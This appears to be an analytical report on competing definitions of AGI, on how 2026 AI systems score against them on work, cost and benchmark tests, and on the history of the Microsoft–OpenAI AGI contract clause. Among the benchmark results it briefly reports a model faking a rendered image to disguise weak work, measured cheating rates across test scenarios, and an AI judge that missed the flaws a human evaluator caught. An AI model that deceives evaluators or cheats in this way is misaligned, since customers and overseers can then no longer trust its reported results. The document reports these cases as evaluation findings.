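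The better test setup depends on what the result will be used for. A safety review should use the highest score anyone can get from the model with any available software, since a criminal would use whatever works best. A contract that transfers rights to a product should require testing the product as the other party would receive it, and should specify the software, tools and number of tries in advance.

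## Where the AI systems of 2026 stand under each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a briefing for reporters, Greg Brockman said that people might one day regard the model as the arrival of AGI. He closed with the words Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected AGI to come in a single big moment but now thinks it came in pieces. This was his personal view, and OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

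Three days later Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and promised 400,000 more of the chips that train and run AI. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) contrasts his post with a call the same day from OpenAI's chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year (TechSpot, 2026). In the first, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Huang's company made the 100,000 chips that trained Astra, so he had a commercial reason to praise it. Investors took little notice, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

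Neither man gave a definition or a test. Gary Marcus complained within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester replied in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that critics keep changing the criteria. Marcus had helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but he judged Astra by the ten tasks he had set out with Brundage, several of which seem to demand more than AGI. Forrester has a point about the tasks involving the Pulitzer and the Nobel, but Marcus is right that nobody can check a claim of AGI without a definition.

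### Professional tasks: GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval is the test closest to the wording of the company's Charter. OpenAI researcher Tejal Patwardhan called GDPval "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI" in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025).

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) explains the design. OpenAI took the nine industries that each contribute more than 5 percent of American output. From each, it chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those in which at least 60 percent of the tasks are not physical. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers and registered nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on real work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The AI receives the instructions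 and any reference files, and produces a document, a spreadsheet or slides. Graders from the same occupation compare its work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate the AI's work as better, as good or worse.

In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47.6 percent of the tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had reached 74 percent by February 2026. OpenAI later reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, which appears to be the newest result that human experts have graded.

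These scores count ties as successes, but the Charter requires AI to "outperform" people. This difference can change whether a system meets the definition. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2, at its "xhigh" setting, won 50 percent of its comparisons and tied another 21 percent. It therefore matched or outperformed professionals on most of the tasks, but outperformed them on only half.

TechRepublic pointed out that OpenAI's launch material for Astra gave no GDPval score, and the results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no row for it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, also left out GDPval. It reported only GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models' work with each other and not with human work. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating was 254 points above GPT-5.5's, which on the usual scale means that the judge would prefer Sol's work about four times in five. The rating does not measure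 how often a professional's work is better than Sol's. OpenAI may have changed tests because expert grading is slow and scores were nearing the maximum. Even so, Brockman spoke of AGI without a result on GDPval, the test that best fits OpenAI's definition.

Astra's launch tables include other tests that resemble work. It scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, where Sol had scored 18.1 percent. The tables list no human scores for either test, so the results show how fast AI is improving but not whether it outperforms people.

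### Whole projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives a much lower estimate. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed and priced, such as an animated advertisement or a set of floor plans. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though half cost $200 or less. The AI gets the brief and the files. Three trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

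When the index came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. Those results predate Astra.

GPT-5.5 matched professionals on 84.9 percent of GDPval's tasks but only 6.3 percent of the freelance projects. Brand and Burnham identify several differences between the tests. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours and mostly call for text or office files. The freelance projects take four times as long and mostly call for pictures, video, sound or 3D models. Experts invented GDPval's tasks for the test, whereas clients had paid for the freelance work. The AI systems also lacked some of the freelancers' tools, because programs such as Photoshop do not run on the Linux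 computers the testers used.

The kind of output a project requires probably matters more than its length. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index does not fall as projects get longer, although METR's time horizons, which are based mainly on software tasks, rest on the assumption that longer work is harder. In early runs, evaluators judged 45.6 percent of the failed projects to be of poor quality and 35.7 percent to be incomplete. Some of the poor work looked like a child's. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room.

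An evaluator could catch that only by opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do this work, and it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 percent. The judge had been accurate on the older models used to calibrate it. This is good evidence for Catalini and colleagues' argument that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks, and a reason to be careful with GDPval-AA too.

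Nobody can combine the two tests' results into one verdict without knowing how much paid work resembles each test. If all non-physical work resembled one or the other, more than about 56 percent would have to resemble GDPval for GPT-5.5 to match professionals at most of it. But much work resembles neither, because both tests give the AI complete instructions and accept one final answer, and neither includes talking to a client who keeps changing her mind. Brand and Burnham expect that workers would delegate more tasks to an AI with perfect scores, but that even such an AI would not automate whole occupations.

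Robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), and these tasks take up 34 percent of all working hours. Together, robots and language models can affect about 80 percent of working time. That figure measures exposure, so it doesn't show that these systems can do "most work". Robots can do most of these physical tasks only in limited settings, and they can do little of a nurse's physical work even under highly controlled conditions.

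### What the work costs

OpenAI's cost figures mostly compare its models with other models. The saving of about 57 percent per completed coding task is relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that for customers "the result that matters is the completed task", and reports that Sol helped cut the cost of running OpenAI's models by 20 percent. Neither figure includes a human worker's wage, so neither can show that AI is cheaper than people.

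Astra's runs on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 support Brockman's case for judging price by the task. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 35.2 percent with no extra reasoning, in a run that cost $49,791, and 62.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting, in a run that cost $26,098. Both runs used the benchmark's standard software. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $18 per completed game, according to the same page. By this rough comparison, the $18,817 cost of Astra's best run would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games, probably far more than the test contains.

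OpenAI estimated in 2025 that models did the professional tasks in GDPval about 100 times more cheaply than experts. The estimate counts only the price of running the model, not human oversight. Suppose a professional charges $400 for a task and an AI attempt costs $4. If 85 percent of the attempts are good enough and checking each one costs $100, a completed task costs $104 / 0.85, or about $122, which makes the AI about three times cheaper than the professional instead of 100 times.

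The cost advantage could disappear on freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and 15.8 percent of its attempts succeeded. That comes to at most $950 per accepted project before any checking, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancer. The actual cost was lower because Fable 5 did not always spend the full $150. Trying Fable 5 before hiring a freelancer would save money on an average project if the attempt and the check together cost less than $100. On a $200 project, they would have to cost less than $32, which would pay for little of an expert's time.

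The clearest success is in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) used 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of them, for under $3 each on average. If an expert's day costs $500, a person would be cheaper only if checking each answer cost more than about $487. But checking is not trivial. The graders first marked several of Astra's answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The problems were also well defined, whereas physicists spend much of their time deciding what to calculate.

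By contrast, Anthropic finds that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if robot prices kept falling at their past rate. If its three-quarters figure is a share of hours, physical tasks make up about 45 percent of all working hours. To do most paid work more cheaply than people, AI would then have to be cheaper in more than 91 percent of the remaining hours. Nobody has measured that share with the cost of checking AI's work included, but scores on the Remote Labor Index make 91 percent very unlikely.

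### Profit

No known figure puts OpenAI near $100 billion in profit. Friar says that its products reach more than one billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses, but she gives no profit figure. The April 2026 dispute over Anthropic's accounts implied that OpenAI's annual revenue was between $22 billion and a little over $30 billion, which sets a rough upper limit on its annual profit. Even with no costs, OpenAI would have needed about three years at the top of that range to earn $100 billion.

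Its revenue may have grown a lot since then, but Anthropic's third-quarter loss shows that fast growth does not guarantee a profit. A financial threshold of this size is therefore far from being met, unless a contract counts what a system could earn in future.

### What Astra can do

Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes, and 99.9 percent with software that preserves its reasoning. With the latter software and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

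Much of the press coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but Sol had used the standard software. Astra scored 62.7 percent with that software, which is the fairer comparison, as The Next Web explains in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is still a large improvement in two months, and 62.7 percent is above the 48 percent that TechRepublic gives for the average human tester. But Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported 99.95 percent with the older Claude Opus 5, which had scored about 30 percent without that company's software.

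ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It says it is "not claiming" that Astra meets this definition. Astra has passed a test that people can pass and that ARC Prize's founders expected AI to keep failing for longer, but the definition covers far more than the test does.

Astra's other results are uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scored 57.2 percent, below the 65.0 percent of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level of danger in its safety framework.

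There is less evidence on whether AI systems meet the broader definitions. The newest scores in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper are for GPT-5, which was weakest at storing long-term memories. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding tool, Astra can keep notes during a long job and search material it can no longer see. A grader would have to decide whether that counts as memory or as an aid that hides the lack of it. The AGI Society says that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence, and a full profile under Google DeepMind's ten faculties would need tests of this kind.

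OpenAI could count one or two of the ten tasks on Marcus and Brundage's list, depending on whether the list allows several systems to share the work. In September the company announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and that Astra had then put the proof into a form that a computer can check. By that account, Astra did something very close to the tenth task, and there is a good case that the stronger model did the ninth, which is to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The AGI Society, however, warns against crediting one system with what another has done.

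OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models in November. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it tests. The security start-up Gray Swan found in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios and Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent. Even rare cheating adds to the cost of using AI at work, because customers who cannot tell which runs involved cheating have to check them all.

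Wang (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance on TASTE, a benchmark that asks models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Human experts agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. A system can apparently solve research problems that would take an expert a day and still be poor at judging which research is worth doing.

### AI use and jobs in 2026

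A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Potts's *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (2026) reports that research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis also found less use of AI at work than the industry's claims suggest.

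Any effect on jobs should appear first among young people, because firms can stop hiring more easily than they can dismiss staff. Three studies from 2026 looked for it:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.
- In France, the Banque de France found in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total employment in those occupations had not noticeably fallen.
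- In Canada, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the other two, since a weak job market can hurt young people whether or not AI affects their work. But a weak job market does not explain why the fall in France was larger in exposed occupations. Most likely, AI has reduced some entry-level hiring and has had little effect on total employment so far.

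Layoffs are an even smaller effect. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. The count could be too high if companies blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low if they avoided mentioning it. American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026.

### Verdicts by definition

In the table, "not met" means the available evidence points clearly against the claim. "Evidence missing" means nobody has made the necessary measurement, so the claim could still be true.

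| Definition | Verdict, December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most non-physical paid work at least as well as people | Evidence missing | GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, and nobody knows how much work resembles each |
| AI outperforms people at most paid work, including physical work | Not met | Robots can do most of their tasks only in limited settings |
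| AI exceeds a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Not met | The best result on freelance projects is 15.8%, against an easier standard |
| AI does most non-physical paid work more cheaply | Evidence missing | Published costs leave out most of the checking |
| AI does most paid work more cheaply, including physical work | Not met | Robots are cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks |
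| $100 billion in profit | Not met | OpenAI's annual revenue was at most about a third of that in April |
| World growth of 10% a year | Almost certainly not met | Figures for the full year are not yet available, but most firms do not use AI |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Cannot be decided | The definition has no fixed tasks or pass mark |
| 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Evidence missing | The paper's newest score is GPT-5's 57% |
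| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person | Evidence missing | Astra passed ARC-AGI-3, which covers only small, closed games |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Evidence missing | By OpenAI's account Astra has come close to completing one, and the bet runs until the end of 2027 |
| AI has actually replaced people in most work | Not met | Three-quarters of American businesses do not use AI |

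## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 2019 to 2026

Under the contract in force in early 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could have lost its rights to all later models if OpenAI's board had declared that one of its systems was AGI. Greg Brockman's reference to an "AGI era" in September 2026 did not affect Microsoft's rights, because the two companies had removed that provision four months earlier. They kept nearly the same definition of AGI for most of the contract's duration, but changed who decided whether a system met it and what happened if one did.

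### The 2019 agreement

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). To cover its costs, OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison). Microsoft could build products on pre-AGI technology but had no claim on AGI itself. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site, reported the same limit in its coverage of Satya Nadella's May 2026 testimony about the early agreements.

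He was testifying in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission, and the 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in that trial. The 36-page contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The wording matches the Charter's definition except that "systems" has become "a system", so a collection of specialised programs could not qualify together. The definition does not specify which humans, which work or how to count "most".

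The trial did not fill those gaps. In their live coverage, Lopatto and Field (2026) noted the definition on a day when the jurors looked bored by a series of legal documents. The judge had told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reported, and she stopped both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

OpenAI's nonprofit board decided whether a system was AGI, and Wired reported in 2025 that it could do so alone. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises start-ups, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it would be "unusual" for a board to make such a decision, but that this board had a legal duty to OpenAI's mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI. The arrangement makes sense if the aim was to keep the most powerful technology out of investors' hands. It also let one of the two parties decide, as in the version of the invented contract in which Alder tests its own system.

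In a 2023 joke that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors the limited return it had promised them and then cutting ties, leaving them with "no legal recourse". In fact, Microsoft could have sued, and a court would then have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

Microsoft had reasons to accept these terms in 2019. AGI seemed far away, and the company expected to earn its money elsewhere. In an internal email, included in court documents that GeekWire examined, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the real money would come from Azure, the company's cloud business. She also observed that the limit on investors' returns was larger than 90 percent of public companies and so hardly a constraint. Microsoft also gained the right to approve "Major Decisions", including any change to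 OpenAI's structure. Such decisions needed the consent of partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. Six years later, this veto gave Microsoft something to trade for the AGI clause.

### Sufficient AGI

By January 2023, ChatGPT was a success and Microsoft was investing another $10 billion in OpenAI. The companies added a second test to their contract, called "sufficient AGI". OpenAI would meet it when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

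Most of this money would have gone to Microsoft. The table shows the limits on its returns, as given in Ithildin's summary of the court filings, *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*.

| Investment | Amount | Maximum return |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion |

The total matches the target in Microsoft's planning documents, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes. The $100 billion threshold was therefore roughly the sum at which OpenAI could pay Microsoft off, and had little to do with the abilities of an AI system. Ithildin lists a separate limit of $150 billion for the company through which OpenAI's employees held their interests. If the parties had included that money, the same AI would have needed to earn two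 and a half times as much to qualify.

The amount owed was also due to grow. Under the terms Ithildin summarises, the $60 billion limit rose by 20 percent a year from January 2025, so after *n* increases Microsoft's maximum return would have been

$32 billion + $60 billion × 1.2ⁿ.

After four increases, this comes to about $156 billion. GeekWire's report on a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board suggests a faster rise, with the whole return roughly doubling within four years. If the threshold followed the amount owed, as its reported wording implies, the contract's definition of AGI became harder to meet each year.

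According to Wired's 2025 account, to meet the test OpenAI had to show that its models could generate the profits, but did not have to earn them first. Microsoft had to agree, which the board's test did not require, but it could not refuse unreasonably. A court might have had to settle any disagreement.

The result of such a forecast depends on the growth rate and period it assumes, and the reported wording sets neither. Suppose a new model makes $10 billion in profit in its first year. If profits stay flat, it earns $50 billion in five years and falls short. If they grow by 50 percent a year, it earns about $132 billion in the same period and passes. Without a time limit, even the flat forecast passes after ten years. Microsoft could have had good grounds to reject a forecast of 50 percent growth, and OpenAI could still have had a fair case that the rejection was unreasonable.

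Reports also differ on how the two tests fitted together. The Information, as quoted by Willison, reported that the contract recognised AGI "only when" OpenAI had systems with this earning power, which would have ended the board's power to decide alone. Wired described sufficient AGI as an addition to the board's test. GeekWire's history supports Wired's account, since it describes a declaration by OpenAI's board as enough, until the changes of October 2025, to cut Microsoft off from future models.

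### Who gained from an early declaration

OpenAI had reasons to want AGI to arrive early under the contract, because it could then have kept its new models from Microsoft and sold them without giving Microsoft a share. Microsoft wanted AGI to arrive later, because losing access to new models would have hurt its own products. Nadella testified that his company had outsourced much of its core development and taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI".

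The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI, though accounts of the restriction's scope vary. Wired reported that Microsoft could not use OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI, alone or with others. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft later described a broader restriction that also limited the size of the models Microsoft could train. The companies' October 2025 announcement fits the broader version better, because it presents Microsoft's freedom to pursue AGI independently as new and covers AGI built with OpenAI's technology in a separate term. A declaration of AGI could therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models before it had built a replacement.

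Each side's public view of AGI suited its interests. Nadella's benchmark of 10 percent world economic growth was about as late a trigger as anyone has suggested, and Microsoft would have kept its rights until it was met.

OpenAI's board could have tried to declare AGI at any time for six years and never did. Let *G* be the value to OpenAI of the rights it would recover, *q* the chance that its declaration would survive a legal challenge, and *C* the cost of falling out with Microsoft. Declaring AGI pays only if

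*qG* > *C*.

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power and money, so *C* was large. Suppose the rights were worth $50 billion, a declaration of AGI had a 20 percent chance of success and a breakdown would have cost $15 billion. OpenAI could then have expected to gain $10 billion and lose $15 billion by declaring AGI, so it would have done better not to. But if it found other suppliers and the cost of a breakdown fell to $5 billion, a declaration would have become worthwhile even if its AI had not changed. Microsoft would have had reason to worry well before that point, because it could not know exactly how OpenAI judged the odds.

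### The five-level paper and the coding agent

The conflict affected what OpenAI was willing to publish, according to Wired. Its researchers had written a paper, *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, that described a scale instead of a single point at which AI becomes AGI. A September 2024 version put most of OpenAI's models at the first level, with some approaching the second. People familiar with the matter told Wired that the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. OpenAI described the levels as an early attempt at terminology and said the document was not a scientific research paper.

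Publishing the paper could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI. If OpenAI had done so six months later, Microsoft's lawyers could have asked how a company with first-level models had reached AGI so quickly. The scale would not have been part of the contract, but it would have been evidence of what OpenAI itself thought. Keeping the paper unpublished left more readings of the Charter's wording available. OpenAI may have had other reasons for not publishing it, and Wired's sources were anonymous.

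The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI executives had discussed, during the same period, declaring AGI on the basis of an AI coding agent, a system that writes and tests software with little supervision. Even an agent better than any programmer would struggle to meet the contract's definition directly, because programmers earn only a few percent of American wages. OpenAI would have had to argue that the agent could do most other work by writing programs for it. That argument has some merit, since programs can replace a good deal of office work, but it relies on predicting what the system might build instead of measuring what it does.

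If the reports are right, OpenAI withheld a scale that might have delayed a declaration of AGI and considered a standard that would have led to an earlier one. Both actions fit its interest in an early declaration, but they don't show that it would have made one. Talking about a declaration might have been useful enough to OpenAI without making one.

### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 each company needed the other's consent. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft could block the change, and a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on completing it by the end of the year. Microsoft wanted protection from the AGI clause. The companies signed a memorandum in September and completed the deal on October 28.

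OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The definition of AGI evidently did not change. The bigger change was to the effect of a declaration, because many of Microsoft's rights now had fixed end dates.

| Term | How long it would last |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
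| The exclusivity of Microsoft's rights, and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to programmers | Until AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI |
| Limits on the computing power behind any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology | Until a declaration of AGI |

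A verified declaration of AGI could no longer end Microsoft's rights to the models themselves. "Research" did not include their architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running them, so Microsoft would keep all three. It would have lost the methods OpenAI used to develop models, its exclusivity and its share of revenue. OpenAI described the limits on computing power for Microsoft's own AGI work as well above what the leading models of the time used.

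The announcement describes the AGI trigger differently for different provisions. Exclusivity lasted until "AGI", revenue sharing until the panel had verified it, and the computing limits until someone had declared it. If the panel had taken a year to verify a declaration, the computing limits on Microsoft would have ended a year before OpenAI's payments. The full contract may well have been more consistent.

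Revenue sharing gave both sides a strong interest in when the panel verified AGI. OpenAI's revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025, and press reports put Microsoft's share at about 20 percent. That comes to at least $4 billion a year, or about $11 million for every day the panel took. Microsoft also received about 27 percent of OpenAI's shares in the restructuring, so if the payments had stopped, it would have indirectly recovered about $1.1 billion of the $4 billion. Its net interest in a later verification was smaller than before, but still close to $3 billion a year.

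The companies never disclosed who would sit on the panel, how many members it would have or who would appoint them. They published no test, standard of proof or deadline, and did not say whether the loser could appeal or how soon OpenAI could try again after a rejection. These omissions matter a lot because the definition is so vague that whoever chose the members could have heavily influenced the decision. A panel of economists might have asked what share of wages went to work the system could do, while a panel of computer scientists might have looked at benchmarks. In *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, Alex Heath, who writes the newsletter Sources, said the arrangement looked like "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

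The panel could only verify a declaration of AGI after OpenAI made one, so it guarded against a premature declaration but not a late or missing one. This arrangement was reasonable in October 2025, because OpenAI had the most to gain from declaring AGI and could be expected to do so. It would be a poor design for a safety rule, since a company that faced new duties after a declaration could avoid them by never making one.

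### Dates in place of a trigger

On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it has been reached were unchanged. OpenAI added that the day's announcements did not alter the October 2025 terms. The companies amended the contract again on April 27, 2026.

According to OpenAI's (2026) summary of the new terms, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The Verge concluded in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*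 that the companies had dropped the AGI clause, and Willison interpreted the phrase about technology progress the same way.

The limit on payments is $38 billion, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cites. At 20 percent, OpenAI would reach it after $190 billion of revenue. Like sufficient AGI, this is a financial threshold, but it is a far better one because both companies can check their bank records to see how much OpenAI has paid, without forecasting anything or deciding what counts as AGI.

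The amendment removed OpenAI's chance to stop paying before 2030 and Microsoft's chance to receive payments after it. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have stopped paying as soon as the panel verified AGI, perhaps in 2027. The announcement gave no other end date, so if the panel never verified AGI, the payments might have continued long after 2030. If OpenAI paid $4 billion a year from the start of 2026, payments through 2030 would total $20 billion. Under the October terms, the total would have been $8 billion if the panel verified AGI at the end of 2027, or $40 billion if it did so at the end of 2035. On payments alone, the amendment was good for OpenAI if it expected the panel to verify AGI after 2030, and bad if it expected an earlier date.

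The payments were only part of the bargain. Heath argues that OpenAI wanted computing power from other providers, such as Amazon, and that this was worth more to it than anything it might gain by declaring AGI. A company whose sales depend on how much computing power it can get could sensibly make that trade even if it expected AGI the following year, so we can't infer OpenAI's forecast from the payments.

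Brockman's remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra show what the amendment changed. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it as one.

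Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI's lawyers would have had to handle the same question. A formal declaration would have gone to the panel, which would first have had to decide whether "economically valuable work" includes physical work. Astra clearly fell short if physical work counts, but otherwise the panel would have lacked the evidence to decide. In a later dispute, Microsoft could also have quoted any casual remark about an "AGI era" or used OpenAI's earlier doubts against it. Once the trigger was gone, Brockman could be enthusiastic and vague without contractual consequences.

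### Whether vagueness was the problem

The clause seems to have failed because nobody could say when its condition had been met. In nearly seven years it never produced a date for AGI. The companies added a financial test, then a panel, and finally dropped the condition. Brockman himself described AGI at the Astra briefing as a "gray, fuzzy thing", and a concept that vague is a poor basis for transferring property.

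But a precise definition could have been worse. In 2019 the natural choice would have been a benchmark, and AI models soon passed the benchmarks of that time. Researchers introduced SuperGLUE, a set of difficult language tests, that year, and models had passed its human baseline by early 2021. If the contract had used that baseline as its definition, Microsoft would have lost its rights to new models nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, which few people would now call AGI. The companies could have chosen a harder test, but they would have been guessing about technology that did not exist yet.

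Another explanation is that the clause was useful to OpenAI because it was vague. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI at any time, and Microsoft could not be sure that a court would reject the declaration. If the contract had set a clear test that OpenAI had plainly not met, OpenAI could have threatened only to meet it some day. The story of the five-level paper supports this view, since a company that wanted clarity would have had less reason to worry about publishing a scale. So do the 2025 reports that Microsoft was pressing OpenAI to remove the clause, since companies do not usually bargain hard over a term they consider meaningless.

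In October 2025, OpenAI won Microsoft's approval for its restructuring and more freedom to work with other companies, while Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. But Microsoft received rights to models made after AGI, $250 billion in promised Azure purchases and an end to the limit on its returns. The companies agreed on these terms as a package, and Microsoft's veto over the restructuring also gave it strong leverage, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much of the result was due to the AGI clause.

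The timing suggests that vagueness alone gave OpenAI little bargaining power. In October 2025 the definition stayed just as vague, but OpenAI lost the power to apply it alone and could no longer use it to cut Microsoft off from new models. Six months later, OpenAI gave up the rest of the clause in exchange for access to other clouds and a limit on its payments. The clause probably gave OpenAI real bargaining power while its board could interpret the definition alone and do Microsoft great damage. Because the panel and the smaller consequences were introduced together, it is unclear from the history which mattered more.

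The clause was originally meant to keep AGI under the control of a nonprofit with a duty to the public, a purpose largely missing from both explanations. That protection ended in October 2025, when Microsoft obtained rights to models made after AGI. A better definition of AGI would not have preserved it, because Microsoft and OpenAI were free to change the clause they had agreed to.

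## Milestones in other contracts

Two months before Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their AGI clause with fixed dates and a cap, OpenAI signed a contract with Amazon that reportedly made $35 billion depend on AGI. Amazon published most of that contract in its securities filings, so anyone can check the reports against it.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Under the terms in Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on February 27, Amazon had to buy $15 billion of OpenAI shares on March 31. It had to buy another $35 billion once OpenAI listed on an American stock market or met "specified milestones", whichever came first. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

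The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon redacted the definition. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares five business days after receiving notice. Unlike the Microsoft contract at the time, the visible text doesn't require an independent panel to confirm the event, though the redacted definition could. Amazon also redacted a set of "Specified Events" that could delay the purchase.

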